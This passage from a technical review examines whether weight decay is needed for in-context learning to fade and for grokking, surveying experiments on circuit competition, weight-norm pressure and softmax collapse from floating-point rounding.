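The failure comes from adding the logits, because increasing attention's contribution then always lowers the loss when the context contains the correct answer, even after the MLP has memorized everything. Gradient descent therefore never reduces w. It can do so if the two solutions share something that can't fully support both.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, describe competing circuits with a mixture instead of a sum. If circuit a assigns probability $p_a$ to the correct answer and circuit b assigns $p_b$, the network assigns

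$$p = \vartheta\,p_a + (1-\vartheta)\,p_b$$

where ϑ is between 0 and 1. The gradient of the loss pushes ϑ up when $p_a$ is larger than $p_b$ and down when it is smaller. Suppose ICL is circuit a and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95. While memorization gives it only 0.6, training increases ϑ and the network relies on ICL. If memorization later reaches 0.99, training starts to reduce ϑ, and ICL fades with no weight decay at all.

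Gibson and colleagues use this mixture to explain which circuit forms first, but the same arithmetic applies to a later switch. In the two-layer picture network, ICL and the hybrid strategy similarly compete for the first-layer attention heads. Each head's attention adds up to one, so giving more to one strategy leaves less for the other. A small loss advantage for the hybrid strategy can then dismantle ICL, whereas in Nguyen and Reddy's model it can't.

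This explains how both results can be right. Nguyen and Reddy show that decay is necessary for ICL to be lost when the circuits are independent and their logits add. Networks that lose ICL at λ = 0 must violate at least one of their assumptions, and the shared heads are the obvious candidate for the violation in the two-layer picture network.

Fading doesn't require two separate circuits. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied kernel regression, which fits a weighted combination of fixed features, on a task similar to the in-context regression that Carroll's group used. The memorizing solution to this task is a sum of simple and complicated terms. Kernel regression learns the simple terms first, and those up to degree three happen to approximate the general method, which also works on new tasks. With more data, it learns the more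 complicated terms and its predictions move toward the memorized tasks.

With 16 training tasks, the error on new tasks fell and then rose, while the error on the training tasks kept falling. Here the general solution is an unfinished version of the memorizing one. There is no separate ICL circuit for decay to shrink, so it makes no sense to ask whether decay falls on the right circuit. An L2 penalty in kernel regression holds back the slowest-learned terms most, so a stronger penalty should help preserve the general solution. The whole-network result in the picture task went in the same direction.

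Turnbull and Simon also substantially delayed memorization in transformers by removing the more complicated statistical patterns from the training tasks, without changing the number of tasks. This is evidence that their account applies beyond kernel methods, though it doesn't rule out separate circuits in other networks.

### Why layers are a poor guide to circuits

Selective decay can be interpreted as a test of norm pressure on a particular solution only if the experimenter knows which layers implement that solution. Experimenters usually assume that attention does in-context learning and MLPs store memories. This assumption is true by construction in Nguyen and Reddy's reduced model, but it is often false in larger networks.

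Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits in a transformer with two attention layers and two MLPs. They trained it on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The network can estimate these probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for chains it wasn't trained on, or it can identify which training chain produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities. For K between about 94 and an estimated 7,000, the network used the first method early in training and later switched to recall.

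The recall circuit uses all four parts of the network. The first attention layer and MLP encode pairs of neighboring states, the second attention layer averages them, and the second MLP uses the average to retrieve the right probabilities. The general circuit also uses both attention layers, and in the trained network, much of its information passes through the first MLP. Applying weight decay only to the attention layers or only to the MLPs would therefore still affect both solutions.

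Decay on the second MLP alone might come closer to isolating recall. In a simplified version of the recall circuit, removing a hidden layer from this MLP caused a tenfold drop in the number of chains at which recall still had an advantage, while removing one from the first MLP made almost no difference. This suggests a more specific explanation for the picture task, which is that decay on the MLPs protects ICL by limiting their ability to retrieve memorized labels.

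The switch to recall in these networks doesn't seem to need heavier decay on attention. The group lists one decay strength, 10⁻³, with AdamW and a learning rate of 10⁻³, and attributes the switch to the lower loss that recall can reach. But they don't report the switch at zero decay, so this doesn't test whether it happens without weight decay.

Attention layers can also store memories without MLPs. The two-layer picture network that Singh and colleagues analyzed had no MLPs, yet it learned the hybrid strategy, which depends on memorized labels. So did a version with only one attention layer. When they added MLPs and trained on fewer characters and drawings, the network recalled many more labels without help from the context. MLPs may therefore matter more for pure IWL than for the hybrid strategy, and the effect of weight decay on them could depend on which of the two replaces ICL.

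Language models show a similar overlap. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) examined how the Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, memorize text word for word. In the first 10,000 training steps, a mechanism shared across memorized texts formed in a first-layer attention head. Weight decay contributed to forgetting in the lower layers, but less so in larger models. In the largest models, weight decay on average pushed slightly toward memorization.

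### What decay on attention penalizes

Even when attention does carry out ICL, decay on its weights isn't simply a penalty on one number such as w. An attention layer multiplies pairs of weight matrices together. One pair decides where to attend, and another decides what information to pass on. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove that an L2 penalty on two matrices A and B has the same local minima as a penalty on the nuclear norm of their product:

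$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2\right) \;\longrightarrow\; \lambda\,\|AB^\top\|_*$$

The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions. Penalizing it removes weak directions completely. In a simple linear example with λ = 0.4, a direction with strength 1 shrinks to 0.6 and one with strength 0.2 disappears. If a single matrix computed the same linear map, weight decay with the same λ would shrink these strengths to about 0.71 and 0.14.

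This could matter a lot for ICL. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, the matrix that matches items is β times the identity in 63 dimensions, so its nuclear norm is 63β. Their analysis of fading penalizes only w, not this norm. In the full network, decay on attention may therefore damage the matching, while a strategy that needs only a few directions would be penalized less. Comparing the norms of two attention circuits could miss this difference, because the penalty also depends on how many directions each one uses. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this pressure can hurt language models and that setting attention's decay separately can help.

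The rest of the network can also compensate for decay on one part. Suppose attention passes on a signal of size v and the MLP multiplies it by m, so that ICL contributes vm to the logit. If v = 6 and m = 1, the contribution is 6 and the squared weight in attention is 36. If v = 0.6 and m = 10, the contribution is still 6, but the squared weight in attention is only 0.36. When only attention has decay, the network can avoid most of the penalty by moving the weight into the MLP. Whether ICL survives then depends partly on how quickly the MLP can adjust, and attention may end training with a smaller norm without any loss of ICL.

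### What selective decay can establish

Selective decay can show that penalizing certain weights is enough to preserve or remove ICL in a given network. The picture task and Nguyen and Reddy's experiment together are good evidence that the effect of decay on ICL depends on which weights are penalized. This rules out any explanation in which decay always favors ICL or always opposes it. A report that mentions weight decay without listing the affected layers therefore omits essential information.

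Applying weight decay to only some layers can't show by itself that the preserved solution has the smaller norm. A solution that receives all the decay can lose to one that would need more norm under an equal penalty, as the ratio $\lambda_m P/\lambda_w$ illustrates. It also doesn't show where in the network a solution is, since decay on a layer can affect any circuit that passes through that layer.

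A better experiment would vary the decay on attention and on the MLPs independently, including zero for both, and keep every other setting fixed. The run with no decay at all is essential because, without it, the experimenter could blame decay on attention for a loss of ICL that would have happened anyway. The experimenter should also measure the weight norm of each part and use ablations (removing parts of the network to see what stops working) to check which parts each strategy needs.

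Changing how fast one circuit learns could help separate the effect of learning speed from that of weight norm. Gibson and colleagues reduced the gradient on the first attention layer's link to the previous state, without adding a penalty or changing the network's computation. The general circuit then needed roughly twice as many chains to form. The intervention was targeted because the general circuit's early competitor doesn't use that link. The recall circuit that later replaces the general circuit does use it, so slowing the link's learning during that switch would affect both solutions.

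## Memorizing circuits in grokking when weight decay is lowered or removed

In grokking experiments, networks usually keep their memorized answers when researchers remove weight decay, as expected if pressure to reduce the weight norm normally removes them. Nanda and colleagues first showed this on modular addition. Later experiments with many more decay strengths and random seeds consistently show that weak decay delays grokking, but most stop too early to determine whether grokking would happen much later or never.

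### The run without decay

The network that Nanda's group trained has no normalization layers, so removing weight decay can't slow learning by lowering the effective learning rate. Each training step uses the whole training set, so there is also no sampling noise that removing decay could eliminate.

With λ = 1, memorization takes the first 1,400 epochs, circuit formation lasts until epoch 9,400 and cleanup until epoch 14,000.

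To see these phases, the group used a measure it calls **excluded loss**. The general circuit scores each possible answer c with a sum of waves,

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

where a and b are the two inputs and $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each wave. All the waves peak together when c is the correct answer. The main network uses only five values of k, called its key frequencies. Memorized answers follow no such pattern, so their contribution to the logits is spread thinly over all frequencies.

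Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting the key frequencies from the logits. The deletion barely changes the loss if the network relies on memorized answers, but raises it sharply if the network relies on the general circuit. In four other networks that had grokked, it raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the loss from guessing (4.7).

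With weight decay at λ = 1, excluded loss fell during memorization and then rose as the network shifted to the general circuit. At λ = 0, the network never grokked and excluded loss didn't rise. Nanda's group takes this as a sign that the general circuit does not form at all without weight decay.

That is a different failure from a finished circuit being unable to displace memorization. If decay only cleaned up memorized answers, a network without decay should end up containing both solutions. The λ = 0 run suggests that the network needs decay earlier, to build the general circuit in the first place. One plausible reason is that a network that has memorized everything has almost no loss left, so the gradient gives it little reason to build anything new. Decay keeps eroding the memorized logits, and the gradient then restores them using whichever circuit needs less weight. (Rounding errors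 can also stop learning at λ = 0, and that would look much the same.)

However, the evidence that the circuit is missing is weaker than it looks. Excluded loss rises only if the memorized answers alone no longer fit the training data, and without weight decay nothing obvious weakens them. Suppose memorization gives the correct answer a logit lead of 20 and a partly formed general circuit adds another 5. Removing the general circuit raises the loss from about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, both practically zero. So excluded loss could stay flat while a general circuit grew alongside the memorized answers.

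The group's other measure, restricted loss, would be a better test here. It keeps the key frequencies and deletes nearly everything else, so it should fall if a general circuit is growing, regardless of how much the network memorizes. A network that never groks has no finished circuit to read the key frequencies from, so the experimenter would have to check all 56 possible frequencies. For the λ = 0 run, the group plots training, test and excluded loss from a single random seed.

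### Weaker decay and other regularizers

Nanda and colleagues also trained networks at λ = 0.3 and λ = 3, but their appendix reports the results inconsistently. The text and the caption of the loss curves both state that weaker decay slows grokking. Yet the average grokking times in the text are 3,000 epochs at λ = 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 at λ = 1 and 20,000 at λ = 3, which would mean that weaker decay speeds it up.

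The first and last averages are almost certainly swapped. Swapping them back makes λ times the delay 6,000, about 7,500 and 9,000, so the delay is roughly proportional to 1/λ, as in other experiments. As printed, the products range from 900 to 60,000.

The corrected averages also show that a single run at λ = 0 can establish little. If 1/delay is linear in λ, as in the earlier formula T = c/(λ + μ), the averages at 0.3 and 3 imply a delay of about 54,000 epochs without decay, which is longer than the group's main runs of 40,000. But these averages are far too rough to settle the matter. If the λ = 0.3 runs had taken 30,000 epochs instead of 20,000, the line would pass through the origin and the predicted delay without decay would be infinite.

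The effect of λ also depends on the modulus. With modulus 53, networks never generalized at λ = 1 but did at λ = 5. Nanda's group suggests that memorizing so few pairs incurs little weight-decay penalty, so decay has to be stronger before it favors the general circuit. This does not fit easily with the circuit efficiency theory, which predicts that any positive λ favors the same circuit. If that theory is right, either the λ = 1 runs were too short or something other than efficiency prevented generalization. With modulus 401, networks generalized immediately at every strength from 0.3 to 8, so there was no transient solution to preserve.

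The group then replaced weight decay with other regularizers, using three seeds for each setting. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, produced grokking in all three runs at rates of both 20% and 50%. So weight decay isn't the only thing that can cause grokking, even in this network.

A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights never produced grokking. Nanda's group speculates that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, whereas the angle-adding circuit has to spread it out. A simpler explanation is that the penalty was too strong, since the smallest strength they tried was 1. If the penalty is the plain sum, any network whose absolute weights add up to more than about 4.7 has a higher total loss than a network with all weights at zero, and a transformer with many thousands of weights will easily exceed that. Notsawo and colleagues did get grokking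 with this kind of penalty, so this failure is probably weak evidence about such penalties in general.

### A linear model that never groks without its penalty

One very simple model never groks without a penalty. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) trained a linear model to decide whether a number x is positive. The model takes four inputs: x, x², x³ and sin(100x). It has only two training points, and its initial weights are 0.0005 on x, the useful input, and 0.9 on each of the other three.

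With a penalty on squared weights, the model did well on its training points by about epoch 20 but did much worse on new points until about epoch 1,000. By epoch 2,000 the gap had nearly closed. When Miller and colleagues removed the penalty, they saw no grokking within 1,000,000 epochs in any of five runs.

Training longer wouldn't have helped, because two training points can change the four weights in at most two directions, and only the penalty can shrink them in the other two. The linear model of Levi and colleagues has the same limitation when it has fewer examples than inputs.

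The result does depend on squared error, fixed inputs and an unusual starting point that gives the misleading inputs nearly all the weight.

Grokking also disappeared when Miller's group removed the complexity penalty from two Gaussian process classifiers, which are statistical models that predict a point's label from its similarity to the training points. That penalty compares probability distributions and doesn't measure weight size, so the result supports a role for regularization in general more than a role for weight norm.

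### Larger sweeps from 2026

*Grokking Can Be Steered* gives the clearest contrast between zero decay and a little decay. The experiment trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 31, using Adam with an L2 penalty and five seeds per penalty strength λ. None of the five runs at λ = 0 grokked within 15,000 epochs, and their final test accuracy was zero. All five grokked at every strength from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³. At 10⁻², the networks couldn't fit the training data.

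A strength of 10⁻⁴ is enough, even though AdamW with the same strength and learning rate (0.001) would shrink an unopposed weight by only 0.15% over the whole run. An L2 penalty under Adam can act much faster, so the jump from 0 of 5 to 5 of 5 reflects a larger change in the pressure on the weights to shrink than the two values of λ suggest.

The study also measured the part of the weights that could shrink, at least slightly, without changing the training outputs. The norm of this part started at 29.9. By epoch 750 it had grown to 37.3 without decay, but had fallen to 22.9 at λ = 10⁻⁴ and to 7.6 at λ = 10⁻³. As norm pressure predicts, decay removed weight that the training data didn't need. But no single early threshold separated the runs that grokked from those that didn't. At epoch 300, the runs with λ = 10⁻⁴ had a norm of 31.3 and later grokked, while some networks trained with other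 learning rules had a norm below 28 and never did.

Those other learning rules show that decay isn't sufficient. Four of them kept the usual decay penalty of 10⁻³ but replaced the gradient with a distorted signal, such as only the sign of each entry. All four fitted the training data but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs, and the norm of their unneeded weights stayed high. The study's explanation is that the distorted signal keeps pushing weight back into the directions that decay would otherwise clear. The fact that these networks memorized with decay on is fairly good evidence for that mechanism, although changing the learning rule changes much more than the norm.

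*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* found that a few runs grokked with zero weight decay. The model was a transformer with about 12,000 weights, trained on addition modulo 10 using 80 of the 100 possible pairs, for at most 1,200 to 1,500 epochs. A run counted as grokking if its best held-out accuracy reached 70%.

| λ | Runs that grokked | Average best held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.42 |
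| 0.01 | 27% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.02 |

The paper gives ten runs per weight decay strength, but ten runs can't produce a rate of 27%. That number probably comes from its separate test of rounding effects at λ = 0.01, in which 81 of 300 runs grokked. The first two rows are hard to tell apart, as expected, because with this learning rate and batch size, a λ of 0.01 shrinks a weight with no opposing gradient by only about 20% in 1,500 epochs, compared with about 90% for a λ of 0.1.

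The rounding test also gives a reason not to rely on single runs. Changing the number of processor threads alters only the order in which the computer adds numbers. Even so, it changed the outcome for 49 of the 300 seeds, although the overall success rate stayed almost the same.

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) reports the largest of these sweeps, with 210 runs of a four-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 across 13 weight decay strengths (λ). Almost no runs grokked when λ was below about 0.016, and nearly all did from about 0.1. As λ rose from 0.1 to 2, the time to grok fell from 1,090 epochs to 83. At λ = 10, all the attention heads collapsed into identical patterns.

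Verma explicitly doesn't claim that weight decay is necessary for generalization. The sweep couldn't show that it is, because the threshold comes from a curve fitted to the logarithm of λ, which is undefined at λ = 0.

### Is the lower threshold real?

Networks trained with weight decay below a threshold such as 0.016 might never grok, or they might need longer training than they got in the experiment. The second possibility explains most of the evidence.

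Verma's own estimate of the threshold points this way. It assumes that decay must bring the weight norm close to its final value before training ends, which gives

$$\lambda_c = \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{\eta\,\kappa\,T_{\max}}$$

Here p is the fraction of the drop in norm that has to happen, η is the learning rate, T_max is the length of training, and κ is a correction factor fitted to one run. With p = 0.99, η = 0.001, κ = 18.6 and 20,000 epochs, the formula gives a threshold of 0.012, close to the measured one. T_max is in the denominator, so training twice as long should halve the threshold. The estimate is rough because the fitted κ varied more than twofold between seeds.

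Verma also fits the grokking times with a power law that becomes infinite at the threshold, which would make the threshold a real boundary. The fit relies on runs well above the threshold, so it provides little evidence about what happens below. In a second sweep, with four arithmetic operations, two model sizes and 10,000 epochs, 7 of 40 runs grokked even at λ = 0.003. The threshold therefore doesn't look like a hard limit, although the two sweeps don't directly contradict each other because they pool different tasks.

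Manir and Rupa (2026) provide the best data on this question in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*. They trained a four-layer perceptron on addition modulo 97, using 20% of the pairs and up to 400,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent. The grokking delay is the number of steps between fitting the training data and generalizing.

| λ | Runs that grokked | Average delay in steps | λ × delay |
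|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0 of 3 | | |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 of 3 | 45,300 | 23 |
| 10⁻³ | 3 of 3 | 25,300 | 25 |
| 2 × 10⁻³ | 0 of 3 (didn't memorize) | | |

The last column is almost constant, so the delay is close to 22/λ. At λ = 5 × 10⁻⁵, this predicts a delay of 440,000 steps, just past the end of training, and one of the three runs grokked before training ended. At λ = 10⁻⁵, it predicts 2.2 million steps, more than five times the length of the runs, so their failure to grok is consistent with slow grokking.

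Manir and Rupa didn't run λ = 0, but a straight line for 1/delay through their results at λ = 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ gives a rough estimate of about six million steps without weight decay. Their runs vary enough that the delay could also be infinite.

The results were similar for their one-layer transformer, trained with AdamW. All three runs grokked at λ = 0.1, after an average of about 203,000 steps, but no run did at λ = 0.01. If the delay also scales with 1/λ in this model, grokking at λ = 0.01 would take about two million steps.

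### Why an intermediate strength works best

In most of these sweeps the success rate rises with λ and then falls, a pattern researchers call an inverted U. The useful range varies enormously between setups:

| Network and optimizer | Weak or zero decay | Range that works | Too strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000-weight transformer, AdamW | 20% grok at 0 | best at 0.1 | 1 |
| Two hidden layers, Adam with L2 penalty | 0 of 5 at 0 | 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |
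| Four-layer transformer, AdamW | few below 0.016 | 0.1 to 2 | 10 |
| Four-layer perceptron, gradient descent | 0 of 3 at 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| One-layer transformer, AdamW | 0 of 3 at 0.01 | 0.1 to 5 | not reached |

Much of this variation arises because λ means different things in different optimizers. Manir and Rupa point out that their transformer did best at λ = 5 and their perceptron at 0.001, a 5,000-fold difference. The decay per step differs only 17-fold, at about 0.5% of a weight in the transformer and 0.03% in the perceptron, because the perceptron's learning rate was 30 times higher and its momentum of 0.9 makes the penalty's effect about ten times stronger.

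Verma gives a simple argument for the inverted U by adding a collapsed network, like the all-zero one mentioned earlier, to the comparison of the memorizing and general solutions. Suppose the memorizing, general and collapsed networks have losses of 0.001, 0.002 and 4.7, and squared norms of 900, 400 and 0. When (λ/2) times the squared norm is added to each loss, the memorizing network has the lowest total for λ below 4 × 10⁻⁶, the general network for λ between 4 × 10⁻⁶ and about 0.023, and the collapsed network for λ above that.

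The two ends of the inverted U probably have different causes, though. At the upper end, weight decay is so strong that fitting the data would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the loss, and more training won't change that. At the lower end, the example assumes that memorizing gives a slightly lower loss than generalizing. If the losses were equal, as in the circuit-efficiency theory, weak decay would fail only because it acts slowly. The delays in Manir and Rupa's perceptron fit this explanation better than they fit a real boundary below which the network never generalizes.

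Strong weight decay can also make a network lose held-out accuracy after it has grokked. When Verma trained networks for 20,000 epochs, all five runs at λ = 0.1 kept their accuracy on held-out pairs, but only three of five did at λ = 1. A sweep that records only whether a network ever grokked would count all ten runs as successes.

### Successes at zero decay

A single genuine case of grokking at λ = 0 is enough to refute the claim that grokking requires weight decay, so even the 20% success rate in the 12,000-weight transformer counts against that claim. The rate remains 20% if the accuracy threshold rises from 70% to 80%.

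This counterexample has limits. The success rate at zero decay comes from ten runs, so the true value could plausibly be between about 6% and 51%. The network also started from weights pretrained on ordinary text, and it trained on small random batches, whose noise could help it generalize. More importantly, memorization is brief in this model. At λ = 0.1, training accuracy was never more than a few tenths ahead of held-out accuracy during the transition. The networks that succeeded at zero decay may therefore have generalized almost directly, without first settling into a memorizing solution.

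The failures to grok at λ = 0 are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a network had a 20% chance of grokking without decay, a single run would fail 80% of the time, and five runs would all fail about a third of the time. The five failures in *Grokking Can Be Steered* are more convincing than that calculation suggests, because all five runs ended with zero test accuracy and their weights evolved almost identically across seeds. Nanda's group plotted only one run at λ = 0, so its result can't be compared across seeds in the same way.

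## Grokking that happens without weight decay

Several groups have gotten networks to grok without weight decay, so grokking does not require it. One of these groups also found that many other networks never get past memorization without weight decay because the computer rounds the loss to exactly zero, which stops learning.

### How rounding stops learning

Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, using 40% of the pairs and no weight decay. The network memorized those pairs and stayed at chance on the rest. To find out why, the group looked at the softmax, the step that turns logits into probabilities. If $z_y$ is the correct answer's logit, its probability is

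$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_k)}}$$

Once the network gets every training pair right, it can keep lowering the loss just by raising the leads $z_y - z_k$. The exponentials in the denominator, which the computer adds to 1, then shrink toward zero. A standard 32-bit number holds 24 binary digits, so adding anything below 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸, or $e^{-16.6}$) to 1 gives exactly 1. A wrong answer therefore stops affecting the sum once its logit is more than about 16.6 below the correct answer's. (Prieto's group gives the limit as 2⁻²³, or $e^{-15.9}$, the gap between 1 and the next larger number, but ordinary rounding puts the cutoff at half that gap.) If all 112 wrong answers trail equally, they stop affecting the sum at a lead of about 16.6 when the computer adds them to 1 one at a time, or about 21.4 when it adds them to each other first.

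At that point $p_y$ is exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the gradient for the correct logit, $p_y - 1$, is also 0. The group calls this softmax collapse. The wrong answers' logits still get a tiny gradient, but it isn't enough to keep the network learning. When the group removed the correct answers' gradients from epoch 6,000 on in a network that was on its way to generalizing, the network stopped improving.

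Changing the number format is a cleaner test. The cutoff is a lead of about 7.6 in 16-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit. With larger training sets, networks without decay began to generalize, then stalled as collapse set in. They stalled earliest in 16-bit arithmetic, later in 32-bit, and latest in 64-bit. The number format doesn't affect which solution needs smaller weights, so this is strong evidence that rounding stopped these runs. When trained on 40% of the pairs, though, even the 64-bit networks failed to grok.

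Dataset size may partly explain why earlier experiments at λ = 0 gave conflicting results. A larger training set is harder to memorize, which gives a network more time to generalize before its softmax collapses. Prieto and colleagues point out that Power's group had seen grokking without regularization when the training set was large enough. Nanda's group trained on only 30% of the pairs, and their network did not grok at λ = 0.

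### Two ways to keep the network learning

The first fix replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that changes much more slowly:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the correct logit is 20 and the 112 wrong ones are all −20. In the ordinary softmax, each wrong term is $e^{-40}$ times the correct one, far below the 32-bit cutoff. With the new function, called StableMax, the correct term is 21 and each wrong term is 1/21. The correct answer's probability is only 0.80, which leaves plenty of loss to reduce.

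With this change and λ still at zero, the network grokked on three standard tasks, including the modular addition task it had been stuck on. Its weight norm rose substantially during grokking. On modular addition, the output layer concentrated on a few frequencies, much as in the angle-adding circuit that Nanda's group found. Prieto's group calls this check superficial, but the result suggests that a network can reach the usual general solution without weight decay removing the memorized answers.

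However, StableMax not only changes the rounding but also keeps the gradients much larger late in training. So the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary softmax would lead to grokking in a practical amount of time if computers calculated exactly. It might not, since Lyu and colleagues' two-layer network, trained without decay, generalized only after a training time of more than 10¹⁰⁰.

The second fix targets the growth of the logits directly. In a homogeneous network, scaling up all the weights scales up the logits without changing any prediction. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorization, the updates point largely in this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers (1 would mean exactly the same direction). Their modified optimizer, ⊥Grad, subtracts that part of the gradient g:

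$$g_\perp = g - \frac{\theta \cdot g}{\theta \cdot \theta}\,\theta$$

For example, if the weights θ are (3, 4) and the gradient is (−2, −1), the part of the gradient along the weights is (−1.2, −1.6), and subtracting it leaves (−0.8, 0.6). With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary step would raise the norm from 5 to 5.20, while the projected step raises it only to 5.001.

With this optimizer and no weight decay, a transformer reached perfect test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps. It had no long memorizing phase, so strictly speaking it generalized without grokking. The result is poor evidence that weight norm doesn't matter, because the projection stops the norm from growing much. It does fit the group's view that weight decay helps mainly by limiting the growth of weights and logits.

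Changing how the data is encoded can also eliminate memorization. These networks usually receive each number as a list of 113 digits, all 0 except for a single 1. When Prieto's group instead gave each number a random 14-digit binary code, training and test accuracy rose together without any regularization. Although the task was still modular addition, there was no transient solution for a removal test to preserve.

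### Why a stalled run isn't proof of norm pressure

Weight decay may favor solutions that need less norm per logit, and it also keeps logits small enough to avoid softmax collapse, in which rounding errors stop learning. Setting λ to zero removes both effects. If generalization depends on norm pressure, the network should then keep its memorized solution, but softmax collapse could produce the same result even if norm had no influence on which solution training favors. A stalled run at λ = 0 is therefore evidence for norm pressure only if the experimenter has ruled out softmax collapse.

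An experimenter can easily check for softmax collapse by testing, for each training example, whether the softmax sum exactly equals the correct answer's term. If it does for a large share of the examples, the run has stopped for numerical reasons, and its memorized answers would probably have persisted anyway. Repeating the run in 64-bit arithmetic helps, but collapse will still occur if the correct answer's logit leads the others by enough.

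Prieto and colleagues found two other numerical problems that can stop learning. Under plain gradient descent, an update can be too small to change the weight. In 32-bit arithmetic, changes smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ leave a weight near 1 unchanged, so with a learning rate of 0.01, gradients below about 6 × 10⁻⁶ have no effect on it. Adam usually avoids this because it rescales small gradients, but the gradients can eventually become so small relative to the constant ε in its denominator that learning stops as well.

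Numerical errors can also help a network grok. In 2022, Thilak and colleagues described sudden spikes in training loss, which they called slingshots, under Adam-type optimizers. They found that networks could generalize after these spikes without weight decay. Prieto's group suggests that softmax collapse may cause the spikes. When gradients vanish, Adam's running average of their size shrinks, so if a gradient then returns, Adam divides it by far too small a number. With Adam's usual settings, the resulting steps can be more than six times the learning rate, which could move the network out of collapse. This explanation is tentative, though Nanda's group found that slingshots can disappear in 64-bit arithmetic.

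Slingshots are therefore evidence that grokking does not require weight decay, but they are weak evidence that the loss itself favors the general solution. A run that groks at λ = 0 needs the same numerical checks as one that does not.

### Squared error and large initial weights

Squared error keeps logits from growing indefinitely, because overshooting a target raises the loss. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues showed that shallow networks trained with squared error can grok without regularization. They attribute the delay to a transition from lazy training to feature learning. In lazy training, the weights barely move and the network behaves like a linear model on its initial features. It can fit the training data this way, but it generalizes only once it has learned better features. On this account, slow feature learning eventually replaces the memorizing solution, even without a weight penalty.

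Kumar's group could lengthen or shorten the delay in generalization by multiplying the network's outputs by a constant. Prieto and colleagues found that this works only in networks that would generalize anyway. When they used cross-entropy or added a second hidden layer, no value of the constant produced grokking without regularization. Levi and colleagues' linear models also grok without decay, but they never switch between two solutions, so they show only that generalization can be delayed without a penalty.

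Grokking without weight decay also occurs outside modular arithmetic, and depth doesn't always prevent it. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST digits with λ = 0, after multiplying its usual starting weights by 8. The network fitted the training data by about 10⁵ steps, and test accuracy then climbed to a peak at around 10⁶ steps. They used squared error and 64-bit arithmetic, so softmax collapse could not occur. They also cite Golechha (2024), who reported grokking on real-world data without weight decay while the weight norm rose.

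Large initial weights have a very different effect under cross-entropy than under squared error. When Prieto's group multiplied the weights of an MNIST network by 100, nearly all its training examples were in softmax collapse from the start, and test accuracy jumped only after weight decay had shrunk the weights. The cross-entropy experiment alone would suggest that grokking from large initial weights needs weight decay, but the squared-error network groks without it.

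### A model in which weight decay delays generalization

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that a simple model groks at λ = 0. Each input has one weak but perfectly reliable feature, equal to ε times the label y (+1 or −1), along with d features z that are pure noise. The model's output is

$$f = uv\,\varepsilon y + w \cdot z$$

where u, v and the list w are its weights. Let θ be εuv, the reliable feature's share of the correct output. The general solution has θ = 1 and w = 0.

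The noise features are large and correlate by chance with the training labels, so w adjusts quickly. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, w alone can get nearly all the training labels right while test accuracy stays near chance. Meanwhile, θ grows slowly, at a rate proportional to both ε and θ. There are fewer noise features than examples, so they can't fit the labels exactly, and the remaining error keeps increasing θ. As θ rises, less of the labels is left for the noise features to fit, so minimizing the loss shrinks w in proportion to 1 − θ and removes the memorized answers without any penalty on the weights.

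At λ = 0, the time needed to reach a given test accuracy is approximately

$$T \approx \frac{1}{2\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\,\ln\frac{(1-\theta_0)\,\delta}{\theta_0\,(1-\delta)}$$

Here γ is the number of noise features divided by the number of examples, θ₀ is the starting value of θ, and δ is the value of θ needed for that accuracy. For 95% accuracy at γ = 0.9, δ is about 0.83. If ε is 0.01 and θ₀ is 0.001, T is about 4,250, measured in steps times the learning rate. Unlike T, the time needed to fit the training labels doesn't grow as ε gets smaller.

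Weight decay lengthens the delay. In the same example, the full formula gives a delay of about 5,200 at λ = 10⁻⁴ and predicts that the model never reaches 95% at λ = 10⁻³. Gning and Dohmatob confirmed the second prediction by simulation.

Strong decay blocks the switch and removing decay allows it because the successor has a lower training loss but a much larger norm than the transient solution. For θ to reach 1 when ε is 0.01, the product uv has to be 100, so u² + v² has to be at least 200. The squared norm of the memorizing weights is only about 9. Larger logits can't account for this difference, since squared error fixes the size of the outputs.

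This result is the clearest refutation of the idea that grokking always moves a network toward smaller weights, but it doesn't hold when the noise features outnumber the examples. The noise features can then fit the labels exactly, so no error remains to push θ up, and the model stays near chance. Most networks in grokking experiments have far more weights than training examples, so they may be closer to this case.

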